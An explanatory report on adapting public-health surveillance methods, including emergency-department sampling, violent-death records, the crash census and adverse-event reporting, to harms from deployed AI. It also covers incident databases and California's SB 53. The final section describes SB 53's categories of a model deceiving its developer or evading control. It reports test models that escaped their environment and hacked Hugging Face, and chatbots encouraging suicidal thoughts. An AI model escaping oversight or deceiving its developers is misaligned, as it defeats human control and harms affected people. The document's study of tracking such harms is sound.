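# Public-health-style surveillance of harms from deployed AI

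## What does it mean to put AI harms under surveillance?

Public health surveillance is the continuous, systematic collection, analysis and publication of data on harm in a population in order to act on it. Health departments run surveillance of measles, cancer, birth defects and injuries. In the past few years, some researchers have proposed something similar for harms caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use. For example, a chatbot may encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts, or a driverless car may hit a pedestrian. An event that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm is usually called an AI incident, though the exact wording of the definition varies between databases and laws.

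The word "surveillance" is easy to misunderstand here, because in ordinary speech it means watching particular people. Alexander Langmuir, the first chief epidemiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gave the word its public health meaning. In a 1963 paper, he applied it to populations instead of individual patients with a contagious disease, as Thacker, Qualters and Lee recount in *Public Health Surveillance in the United States*. Public health surveillance still collects personal details. For example, an American clinic can report a measles case without the patient's permission, because federal privacy law makes an exception for public health, as Johnson and Bovbjerg explain in *Surveillance*, a textbook chapter.

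The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Ethics in public health surveillance* (2024), holds that nobody should share surveillance data to take action against individuals, and that police and security agencies should usually get access only through due legal process. This is partly because people who do not trust the system withhold their data or give unreliable data. Records of AI harm would often include private conversations with a chatbot, so the same concern applies at least as strongly to them.

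### The cycle and its vocabulary

A surveillance system starts from a case definition, the written criteria that decide whether an event counts. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001) lists what these criteria can include: symptoms, laboratory results, time and place, and grades of certainty such as confirmed, probable and suspected. Staff collect the cases that fit, sort them by time, place and person, compare the numbers with what they would normally expect, and publish the results. CDC's *Lesson 5*, part of a training course, stresses that the results must reach the people who supplied the data and the people responsible for controlling the problem. Those officials act, then use the next round of data to check whether the action worked.

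The cycle can run quickly on a product already in use, as it did in 1955. Soon after a new polio vaccine came out that spring, doctors began to see polio cases linked to it, and the Surgeon General stopped the programme. Within days, Langmuir's team had set up a national system with daily reports from every state and territory. Within weeks, according to Thacker and colleagues, the team had traced the problem to a single manufacturer. Vaccination restarted within months. Even a small number of cases can prompt action. Oregon State University normally expects no cases of meningococcal meningitis, so six cases over several weeks in the 2017/2018 academic year were enough for it to require vaccination of students aged 25 and under.

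A rate of harm is the number of cases (the numerator) divided by a measure of exposure (the denominator). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", which can be measured in people, miles driven or conversations. Disease trackers can often take their denominators from the census. For most AI harms, no comparable figure is public, because outsiders rarely know how many people use a given system or how many conversations take place.

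In passive surveillance, officials wait for others to send in reports, while in active surveillance they look for cases themselves. A Vermont health department, for example, had an employee contact a sample of medical practices every week to ask about new cases. Active surveillance finds more cases and takes more work, but the cost can be modest. German and colleagues describe a Kentucky project that spent about $4,300 on staff and telephone calls in 1983 to look for hepatitis A cases. It found nine that passive reporting would have missed, and by treating those patients' contacts it prevented an estimated seven more.

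Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system detects. Positive predictive value is the share of recorded cases that are true cases. Suppose chatbot advice leads to 200 poisonings in a year, and a system records 100 reports, of which 80 are genuine. Its sensitivity is 80 out of 200, or 40%, and its positive predictive value is 80 out of 100, or 80%. A looser case definition would probably catch some of the 120 missing cases but also let in more false ones. A system that detects only 40% of cases can still track a trend, as long as that share stays constant.

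### Four things that are not surveillance

Before a model is released, developers and outside evaluators test it by giving it prompts or tasks and grading its responses. These tests measure the model's behavior, but whether anyone comes to harm also depends on who uses the model, how, and at what scale. For example, between 2024 and 2026 news outlets reported suicides, often of teenagers, and the families' lawsuits allege that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. According to Mengesha and colleagues, many of those who died had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. Testing a model with a batch of single alarming prompts will not reproduce those conditions, and an experiment that did would be unethical.

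Scale also matters because testing can miss rare failures that happen often in deployment. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, an evaluator who runs ten thousand test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. A service that handles a hundred million conversations a day would produce it about a hundred times daily.

AI systems can affect people who never use a chatbot. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system may judge a person's insurance claim or set their waiting time in an emergency department. It adds that a model update can change the exposure of millions of people between one observation and the next, so test results go out of date. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, a Stanford HAI policy brief (2025), also points to the limits of testing, noting that released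 models keep behaving in ways their developers did not expect. Testing is still necessary because surveillance can detect an injury only after someone has been hurt, whereas a good test can find the problem beforehand.

Company monitoring comes closer, since a company that runs a chatbot can look for trouble in its own logs, and for most conversations no one else can. But outsiders can do only so much with the results. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate in how many conversations chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users who had sought support. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 in a public incident database and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Only six of the entries were individual cases. The other six were safety tests and composite stories, including one based on an OpenAI statement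 about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. A total in the tens of thousands can only have come from these six.

A single corporate disclosure can outweigh everything that outsiders have gathered, yet they can't check it or make the company repeat it the next year using the same definition. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) object in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that a provider reporting on itself decides what counts as a harm worth reporting. A company's data also cover only its own active users, which Parikh and colleagues compare to studying smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. The company's logs would still be useful to a surveillance system as one source among several.

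An accident investigation explains one event in depth. DeVerna and colleagues open with a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet, consulted ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors worked out what had poisoned him, but they learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to tell them, and they were never able to retrieve the conversation. They could not tell from his case how many other people had done the same thing, whether the number was rising, or whether one product accounted for most of it. Surveillance is meant to answer those questions, though answering them well often takes investigators too, as in 1955, when Langmuir sent officers into the field.

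The largest public collections of AI incidents draw mainly on press reports, so editors' judgements of what is newsworthy take the place of a case definition. Such collections favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm. They are also slow. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles in one such database.

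The press can also end up reporting on itself. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 blog post in which the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced list, said that fraud using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) was now "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the claim to a study.

### Why a raw count of incidents is hard to read

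Suppose that a list of AI incidents doubles in a year. The number on the list mixes together three things: how much people use the systems, how often use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to reach the list. Leaving false reports aside, the relation is a simple product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

If any one of these doubles, the count doubles. The count also doubles if use triples while the rate of harm falls by a third, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. In that case the systems have become safer per use, but more people are getting hurt in total. Someone with only the list could not distinguish this from a year in which a famous lawsuit prompted twice as many people to come forward.

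Abraham and colleagues build their proposal on these three factors, as do Mengesha and colleagues. The two teams share several members, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but epidemiologists have long faced the same difficulty. New diagnostic tests or heightened awareness can increase the number of reported cases while the disease itself stays level. German and colleagues call such changes "artifacts" and note that outbreak investigators often begin by looking for them. AI is a difficult case because all three factors are probably changing at once.

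### Who has proposed borrowing from public health

Early proposals were broad. Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, wanted regulators to adopt public health ideas such as harm reduction, which favors workable improvements over impractical ideals. Schmit knew of no one who had deliberately applied a public health approach to AI rules. A year later, the focus shifted to counting harms. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested, recommended adverse event reporting for AI, citing existing systems for vaccines, aircraft and cars. They hoped to find unanticipated harms and to learn where existing regulators could already act and where the law had gaps. Stanford HAI, in a brief that shares authors with the California report, argued that such a system could start small and would not necessarily require a new agency.

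Health researchers have since made their own proposals. Parikh and colleagues call for registries of AI exposure, modelled on the networks that track drug side effects, to connect AI use with health outcomes. No nationally representative survey yet does this. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), on psychosis associated with chatbot use, suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which the British medicines regulator receives reports of suspected drug reactions. DeVerna and colleagues want people to have a right to their own health conversations with an AI system, so that they can show a harmful one to a clinician and add it to a common record.

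Abraham and colleagues went further and tested the methods. They took incident data from press reports, corrected it for delay, exposure and media attention, and tried to identify the stage each type of harm had reached, much as health agencies did with incomplete case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic. They judged the statistical models inadequate on their own and relied instead on panels of experts who use the models as one input. Their result suggests that better analysis is unlikely to make up for cases nobody collected.

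The comparison with disease has limits too. AI does considerable good, and Parikh and colleagues warn against treating it as a pollutant. A chatbot also behaves differently with each user, so two people with equal hours of use may have had quite different exposures.

Anyone building such a system would have to decide what to record, who should run it and how to protect it. Reports must include the product and its version to be traceable to a maker, as the polio reports were in 1955. Bommasani and colleagues add that designers must also decide who is required to report, who may report voluntarily, and who receives the information. Choosing who should run the system is difficult because the company has the conversation and the hospital sees the patient, but neither normally has both kinds of information. The system needs protection because surveillance generally depends on authorisation from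 legislators, who can also withdraw it. The United States has restricted firearm research in the past and has cut its injury surveillance since 2025. German and colleagues warn that restarting a system after a shutdown can cost substantially more than keeping it going.

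## How do injury surveillance systems work?

US federal agencies track injuries by sampling hospital emergency departments, linking the records on each violent death, counting every fatal road crash, and collecting reports about drugs and vaccines from doctors, patients and companies. These methods differ in cost and in which harms they miss, and a system for AI harms would probably have to draw on more than one.

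### A sample of emergency departments

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for the safety of goods such as toys, furniture and power tools, has run the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) since the 1970s. CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* explains that when an injured person visits the emergency department of a participating hospital, staff ask how the injury happened and write down the answer. A coder at the hospital later reads every emergency record for that day, picks out those that meet NEISS's criteria, and enters the diagnosis, the part of the body, the place, the product involved and a short narrative for each. CPSC's analysts screen the new cases for emerging hazards on the day they come in.

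Investigators also try to interview some of the patients. CPSC selects about 7,000 hospital cases for this each year, and investigators complete 750 interviews, or 11%, according to CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information*.

CPSC cannot read the records of every hospital, so it draws a probability sample. It sorts the country's 4,723 eligible emergency departments into four groups by size, plus a fifth for children's hospitals, and samples from each group. CPSC then weights each case by the number of hospitals in the group divided by the number sampled. It sampled 43 of the 2,984 small hospitals, so one injury in a sampled small hospital counts as about 69 injuries nationally (2,984 ÷ 43).

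Suppose NEISS had a product code for household robots, and coders recorded 61 robot injuries in a year. The table below uses CPSC's hospital numbers and invented cases.

| Hospital group | Hospitals in the country | Hospitals in the sample | Weight | Recorded cases (invented) | Estimated injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 | 10 | 694 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 33.1 | 12 | 397 |
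| Large | 528 | 12 | 44.0 | 9 | 396 |
| Very large | 286 | 11 | 26.0 | 14 | 364 |
| Children's | 65 | 8 | 8.1 | 16 | 130 |
| Total | 4,723 | 100 | | 61 | 1,981 |

The national estimate is 1,981 injuries. The 16 cases from children's hospitals add only 130 to it, while the 10 from small hospitals add 694, so the raw counts are a poor guide to each group's share of the national total. CPSC also adjusts the weights when visit numbers change or a hospital stops reporting. If one of the 12 large hospitals reported nothing for a month, the weight of each of the other 11 would rise from 44 to 48.

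A different draw of hospitals would have given a different estimate. CPSC expresses this uncertainty as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard error divided by the estimate. From this CPSC calculates a 95% confidence interval:

estimate ± 1.96 × estimate × CV

If the CV in the robot example were 0.2, the interval would be 1,981 ± 777, or roughly 1,200 to 2,760.

Estimates of rare harms are much less reliable. If robots injured exactly 70 people every year, and each went to a small hospital picked at random, the chance that any one of them went to a sampled hospital would be 43 in 2,984. In about 36% of years, NEISS would record none of these injuries and the estimate would be zero. In about 37% of years, it would record one and the estimate would be 69. In the remaining 27%, it would record two or more and the estimate would be at least 139. CPSC treats an estimate as unstable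 if it is below 1,200, rests on fewer than 20 cases or has a CV above 33%, and its website does not return such estimates.

Estimates based on thousands of cases can still be fairly uncertain. In 2023 NEISS recorded 6,099 toy injuries, from which CPSC estimated 184,621 nationally, with a confidence interval from 142,012 to 227,229. If the only error were random variation in the count of 6,099 independent cases, the coefficient of variation would be about 1%. CPSC reports 12%, largely because the sample has few hospitals and injuries vary between them. Adding hospitals would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than collecting extra cases from the same ones.

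NEISS can estimate how many emergency visits are associated with a product, but not how many the product caused. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* gives a 2024 estimate of 3,101,789 injuries associated with stairs, ramps, landings and floors, though presumably few of them were caused by the structures themselves.

NEISS also leaves out many injuries by design. CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020) defines an injury as damage to the body from heat, mechanical force, electricity or chemicals, or from a lack of essentials such as oxygen. It excludes most assaults and suicide attempts, injuries at work, and cases that involve only cars or medical devices. A wider programme covered many of these until staff cuts at the CDC ended it in 2025, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management. The data also exclude injured people who stay at home or see a family doctor.

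In July 2026 CPSC announced that a system called NEISS-R would replace the current one in early 2027 (CPSC, 2026). The agency said the current system covered roughly 70 hospitals, with none in 14 states. Manual coding produces tens of thousands of errors a year, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026). Under the new plan, 100 hospitals across all 50 states would send electronic records to a contractor. The contractor's software would pass on only the minimum that CPSC needs, and CPSC would use AI to help analyse it. Software could in principle search those records for the word "chatbot", but it would find the word only if a nurse or doctor had typed it and the contractor's filter had let it through.

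### Joining the records on one death

Many people who die by suicide or homicide never reach an emergency department. For the CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS), state employees called abstractors find these deaths by searching death certificates, or the files of coroners and medical examiners (the officials who investigate unexpected deaths). They look for deaths that fit the case definition, which *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Fowler, Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives as a death from the intentional use of force or power against oneself, another person or a group. The system also includes accidental shootings and deaths of unclear intent. For each death, an abstractor combines the certificate, the coroner's or medical examiner's file and the police report, codes them into hundreds of variables and writes a brief narrative. To check consistency, each state has at least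 5% of its cases coded by more than one abstractor.

In an invented case, a man of 45 shoots himself an hour after killing his former wife. His death certificate shows a suicide, and hers shows a homicide without identifying the killer. The police report states that he killed her, and the medical examiner's file notes that he had been drinking and, according to his sister, had lost his job the week before. An analyst with only the two certificates would count a suicide and an unrelated homicide. An NVDRS abstractor, who also has the police report and the medical examiner's file, links the deaths as one incident and records the relationship, the drinking and the lost job.

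The National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS) covered 44,966 suicides in 2023, and abstractors found some account of the circumstances for 85% of them. Of those people, 31% had been through a crisis in the two weeks before they died or were facing one in the next two. A quarter had problems with an intimate partner, and 21% had told someone that they meant to kill themselves. National death statistics lack this kind of detail, as the previous year's edition of *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* points out.

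Joining records can also correct a count. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research suggesting that official death statistics undercount killings by police. Fowler and colleagues, who work at the CDC, which runs NVDRS, say the system has more complete information on these deaths than any other American source.

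Detailed surveillance data sometimes leads to specific action. Michigan officials found that many suicides among current and former military personnel had happened in natural areas, so the state now prints the national crisis line's number on hunting and fishing licences for active-duty personnel and disabled veterans.

NVDRS is slow, though. States have 16 months after the end of a calendar year to complete that year's records, and the national report on deaths in 2023 came out in October 2026. Since 2025 states have been able to send in provisional data, which can save up to a year. The system also misses some deaths, because California, Florida and Texas supply full records for only some of their counties. It covers about 91% of the deaths it is meant to count.

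A more serious problem for anyone studying causes is that abstractors code each circumstance as present or absent, and "absent" includes "unknown", as *Deaths Related to Domestic Violence in Washington State* explains. The data also lack a comparison group. The National Academies presentation *What is the National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS)* notes that they include no suicide attempts or natural deaths. If 5% of the narratives mentioned a chatbot, nobody could tell from NVDRS alone whether chatbots had raised the risk, because many people who did not die also use them.

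None of the circumstances that Fowler and colleagues tabulate refers to AI. The nearest is a category for people who disclosed their intent "through social media or other electronic means", which covered 378 suicides in 2023. The narratives might contain more information. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025) describes a test in which language models searched them for whether the person had dealt with lawyers or other legal professionals, which NVDRS has no variable for. The quality was similar to that of fully manual coding, and writing the coding rules took hours instead of weeks. Researchers could search for chatbot use in the same way, but they would find only the cases in which an investigator had asked about a chatbot, or come across one, and an abstractor had included it in the narrative.

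### A census of fatal crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has taken a census of fatal road crashes since 1975. The census includes a crash if it involved a motor vehicle on a public road and someone died within 30 days, according to a user's guide titled *overview doc*. State employees code the crashes using police crash reports, driver licences, vehicle registrations, highway department files and death records, and the coded data fill about 30 files. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analyses the census every year, and its *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) breaks the deaths down by type of crash, vehicle and road, and by the age and sex of the driver.

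A census needs no weights and has no sampling error, which is a great advantage for rare events. If driverless cars killed three people in a year, a complete census would record all three deaths, while a sample that caught one death in 40 on average would miss all of them about 93% of the time.

The census is possible because officials already document road deaths thoroughly. Police come to the scene, the car has a number plate, and the driver has a licence on file. There are no comparable records for a death that follows a conversation with a chatbot, and no public register links the user to a particular version of a model. State participation is voluntary, so the census also depends on every state continuing to cooperate.

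NHTSA's census of fatal crashes misses crashes on private land and deaths more than 30 days after the crash. It also doesn't cover non-fatal crashes, so NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* takes its figures on those from a separate source. A fault that mostly causes broken legs would hardly appear in the census.

### Reports that anyone can send in

For drugs and vaccines, the United States relies heavily on reports from people who suspect a side effect. MedWatch, the reporting programme of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers medicines. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the FDA and the CDC run together, covers vaccines. A doctor, patient or relative can fill in a form on suspicion alone, and drug companies must pass on the reports they receive. Staff then code the symptoms into a standard medical vocabulary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for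 Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes MedWatch as one main system with different forms for different groups of people, and suggests that AI reporting could take a similar approach.

This is cheap because the agency does not have to read hospital records, and it can reveal a harm early. In 1999, American health officials suspended a new rotavirus vaccine for infants after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction, less than a year after its approval. Later studies confirmed the link. A hospital sample the size of NEISS could not have produced a stable estimate from so few cases.

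The reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because the agency doesn't know how many people took the drug and felt fine, or how many fell ill and didn't report it. Some reports are also coincidences, and there can be many of these when a product is popular. The suicide rate in the NVDRS data for 2023 was 14.7 per 100,000. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot and died by suicide at that rate, about 14,700 of them would die in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Statistical tests can pick out unusual patterns among the reports, but someone still has to investigate whether the product caused the harm.

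Under-reporting is common but not inevitable. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Pilots and mechanics usually know what a bird strike looks like and where to report it, but a person who has followed bad advice from a chatbot may not recognize the harm or know where to report it.

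### The Haddon matrix

Finding cases is only useful if it helps someone prevent the next one. William Haddon, a doctor and the first head of the federal road safety agency that became NHTSA, devised a grid for this around 1970. Its columns are the person, the agent that does the harm, and the environment. Its rows are before, during and after the event. For a car crash, sober driving belongs under "person, before", an airbag under "agent, during" and a fast ambulance under "environment, after". People had tended to blame crashes on bad drivers, but with Haddon's grid they could see eight other places to intervene.

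The grid below applies this to the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Its entries are examples of what could prevent or limit such a poisoning. Haddon's agent is whatever physically damages the body, here the bromide, but the chatbot is also in the agent column because it is the product that a surveillance system for AI would be designed to trace.

| | Person | Agent (chatbot and bromide) | Environment |
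|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The user checks a drastic change of diet with a doctor | The chatbot asks what the substitute is for and warns that bromide is poisonous | Sellers label sodium bromide as unfit to eat |
| During | The user stops when odd symptoms begin | The chatbot recognises the symptoms in a later conversation and sends the user to a poison centre | A relative or family doctor asks about the new diet |
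| After | The patient tells the hospital about the chatbot | The company recovers the conversation and corrects the model | The hospital tests for bromide early and reports the case |

Six of the nine entries do not involve changing the chatbot. A record with only the model's name and the diagnosis would leave most of the grid blank, which is one reason NEISS coders write a narrative and NVDRS abstractors code hundreds of variables.

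### How the CDC judges a surveillance system

The 2001 CDC guidelines (German et al.) list nine qualities to look for in a surveillance system. They treat usefulness, meaning whether anyone has acted on the data, as a separate question.

| Quality | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | How easy the system is to run | A MedWatch form needs no coder in a hospital |
| Flexibility | How easily the system can take on new kinds of case or data | CPSC can add a product code to NEISS |
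| Data quality | How complete and valid the records are | More than one abstractor codes at least 5% of NVDRS cases |
| Acceptability | How willing people and organisations are to take part | About 77% of the people whom CPSC's investigators reach agree to answer |
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that the system detects | NVDRS covers about 91% of the deaths it is meant to count |
| Positive predictive value | The share of recorded cases that are true cases | Coincidental illnesses lower it in vaccine reporting |
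| Representativeness | How well the records reflect who suffers harm, where and when | NEISS has no hospitals in 14 states |
| Timeliness | How quickly each step follows the one before | CPSC screens NEISS cases the day they come in, while NVDRS takes years to publish |
| Stability | Whether the system runs without failures and is available when needed | NEISS's wider programme ended abruptly in 2025 |

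Improving one of these often makes another worse. NVDRS could publish sooner if it did not wait for police and coroners' files, but it would lose much of its value without them.

### Which design suits which AI harm

Sampling emergency departments would work well for tracking common physical injuries from objects that a coder can recognise, such as household robots, but poorly for harm from dangerous advice. In the bromide case, a coder would at first have seen a poisoning and a chemical but no mention of a chatbot.

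Suicides and killings in which a chatbot may have played a part fit NVDRS better, because police and coroners already ask what was going on in the person's life and whom they had told. The change needed is fairly small. Investigators would have to ask about chatbots, and abstractors would need a variable for the answer. The crash census is the natural model for driverless cars, provided each record shows whether software or a person was driving. Spontaneous reports are best for harms that nobody has defined yet. Psychosis among heavy chatbot users is a good candidate, since a psychiatrist with two unusual cases can report them long before anyone has agreed on a case definition.

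Some serious harms appear in neither NEISS nor NVDRS, even when a hospital treats the patient and writes a record. For example, if a 15-year-old survived a suicide attempt after confiding in a chatbot for months, a NEISS coder following the 2020 rules would skip the case unless a firearm was involved, because the manual excludes most suicide attempts by anyone over 12. NVDRS would also leave it out because it covers only deaths.

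Other AI harms are not injuries that a hospital would treat. Wei and Heim mention a financial scam that cost its victim $25.6 million, sexually explicit deepfakes, election disinformation, and an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. They also list psychological manipulation and violations of civil liberties among the harms that were not anticipated in traditional safety science. None of these is an injury by CPSC's definition, although some may lead to one later.

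Spontaneous reporting could still pick up the scam and the deleted code, because the victims know what they have lost. It would miss cases where a hiring program unfairly rejects a job applicant who never learns that a program made the decision.

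## Who collects reports of AI harm today, and what do they miss?

No agency tracks harm from AI the way the Consumer Product Safety Commission tracks injuries from toys and furniture. As of December 2026, two public databases gather AI incidents from the news, and a few laws require certain companies to report certain events to the government. Anyone can read the databases, but they include only incidents that journalists have covered. The reports required by law can include events that no journalist has heard of, but several of the laws keep the reports confidential, and most cover only rare disasters or one kind of product.

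### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID), an archive that opened in 2020, lets anyone submit a published source, such as a news article. A human editor then decides whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, so that they can say what happened, to whom and in what setting. The event must have caused, or nearly caused, harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

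If the editor accepts the source, they give the incident a number, describe it in about 500 characters, and tag the product, the people harmed, and the companies that built and deployed the system. Later articles about the same event go under the same number, so they don't count as new incidents. A voice-cloning scam counts as a near harm if a bank employee stops the victim from sending the money. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count if nobody relied on it. The editors record allegations without investigating whether they are true.

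The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same story, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor then selects the groups about AI incidents or hazards. A hazard is a danger that has not yet caused harm, so the entries include warnings as well as events. One entry, from 1 December 2026, is about a prediction that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices.

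The two collections give very different totals. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. It recorded fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD monitor peaked at 435 entries in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month, and held about 19,500 by early December 2026. At that average, it would add about 3,900 entries a year, roughly eleven times AIID's total for 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from the OECD monitor's automation, wider range of languages and inclusion of hazards. Neither total is an estimate of how many people AI harmed.

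The growth is hard to interpret, both for the reasons given earlier about raw counts and because of how the databases are compiled. AIID's editors keep adding old events, so the totals for past years change, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. An AIID entry can cover a single victim or a whole fraud campaign, and the guide lets editors list both a campaign and its individual cases. In the OECD monitor, incidents and hazards have increased in number but fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. This is a reasonable use of the data because it treats them as a measure of media attention.

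Both collections start from news, so they include only harms that journalists have covered. A reporter usually needs a date, a document and someone willing to talk, and a death that leads to a lawsuit provides all three. Reporters get none of these from someone who followed a chatbot's poor advice about a rash and recovered three weeks later than necessary. News coverage also favors new kinds of harm. The first lawsuits over a chatbot and a suicide made international news, but the fiftieth may get a paragraph in a local paper or no coverage. A harm could therefore appear less often in the databases as it becomes more common.

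AIID's rules add to this bias by requiring a specific event for each incident. If heavy chatbot use made a million teenagers slightly lonelier, there would be no event to enter. Editors can file such a concern as an "issue", but issues do not count as incidents. Stanford HAI notes that AIID's coverage also leans towards English-language media and prominent incidents, and may under-represent less accessible regions. The OECD's software reads several languages, which should help, but it relies on well-known international outlets and may still miss stories that only a small local outlet carried.

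The databases are still the best public source for many kinds of harm. They cover harms as different as deepfakes and prison surveillance, they preserve the original reports, and their counts can serve as a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues used AIID this way in their study of chatbots and self-harm. Its 2024 entries included only two matching cases, both suicides, which is too few to show a trend.

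### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a handful of companies do this. These developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

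The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
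- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

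Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that can qualify when nobody has been harmed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to an earlier draft narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Most of the harms discussed so far fall outside this law. If chatbots contributed to 200 suicides in California in one year, each death would be a separate incident with one victim, and encouraging suicide is not clearly one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. A company could also argue, probably successfully, that it had never lost control of its model, in which case it would have nothing to report.

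The families could try to report the deaths themselves. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can file confidentially. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident applies to reports from the public too. The law also requires OES to review reports from developers, but not those from the public.

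Even a report that qualifies may contain little. The law requires the form to cover the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model used inside the company. OES can ask for more, but it is not required to ask which model caused the incident or how many people were harmed.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of these incidents triggered California's SB 53. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

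Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. This is unsurprising, because a hack that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage falls outside three of the law's four categories, and the fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed.

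OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face hack but not an injury to a chatbot user. It would also have required OpenAI's competitors to disclose the kind of incident that OpenAI had already disclosed voluntarily.

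Nobody outside government can tell how many reports OES has received, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. From 1 January 2027, OES must give the governor and the legislature an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The State of California's page tracking this requirement, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the deadline but no report filed so far. If OES interprets the threshold as officials did in the Hugging Face case, the first summary could be very short.

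Outsiders can more easily check the public half of SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could notice a missing document because the law required a public one, but it would have had no way to notice a missing incident report.

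In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued OpenAI, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence about one event, but only after someone has learned of that event by other means.

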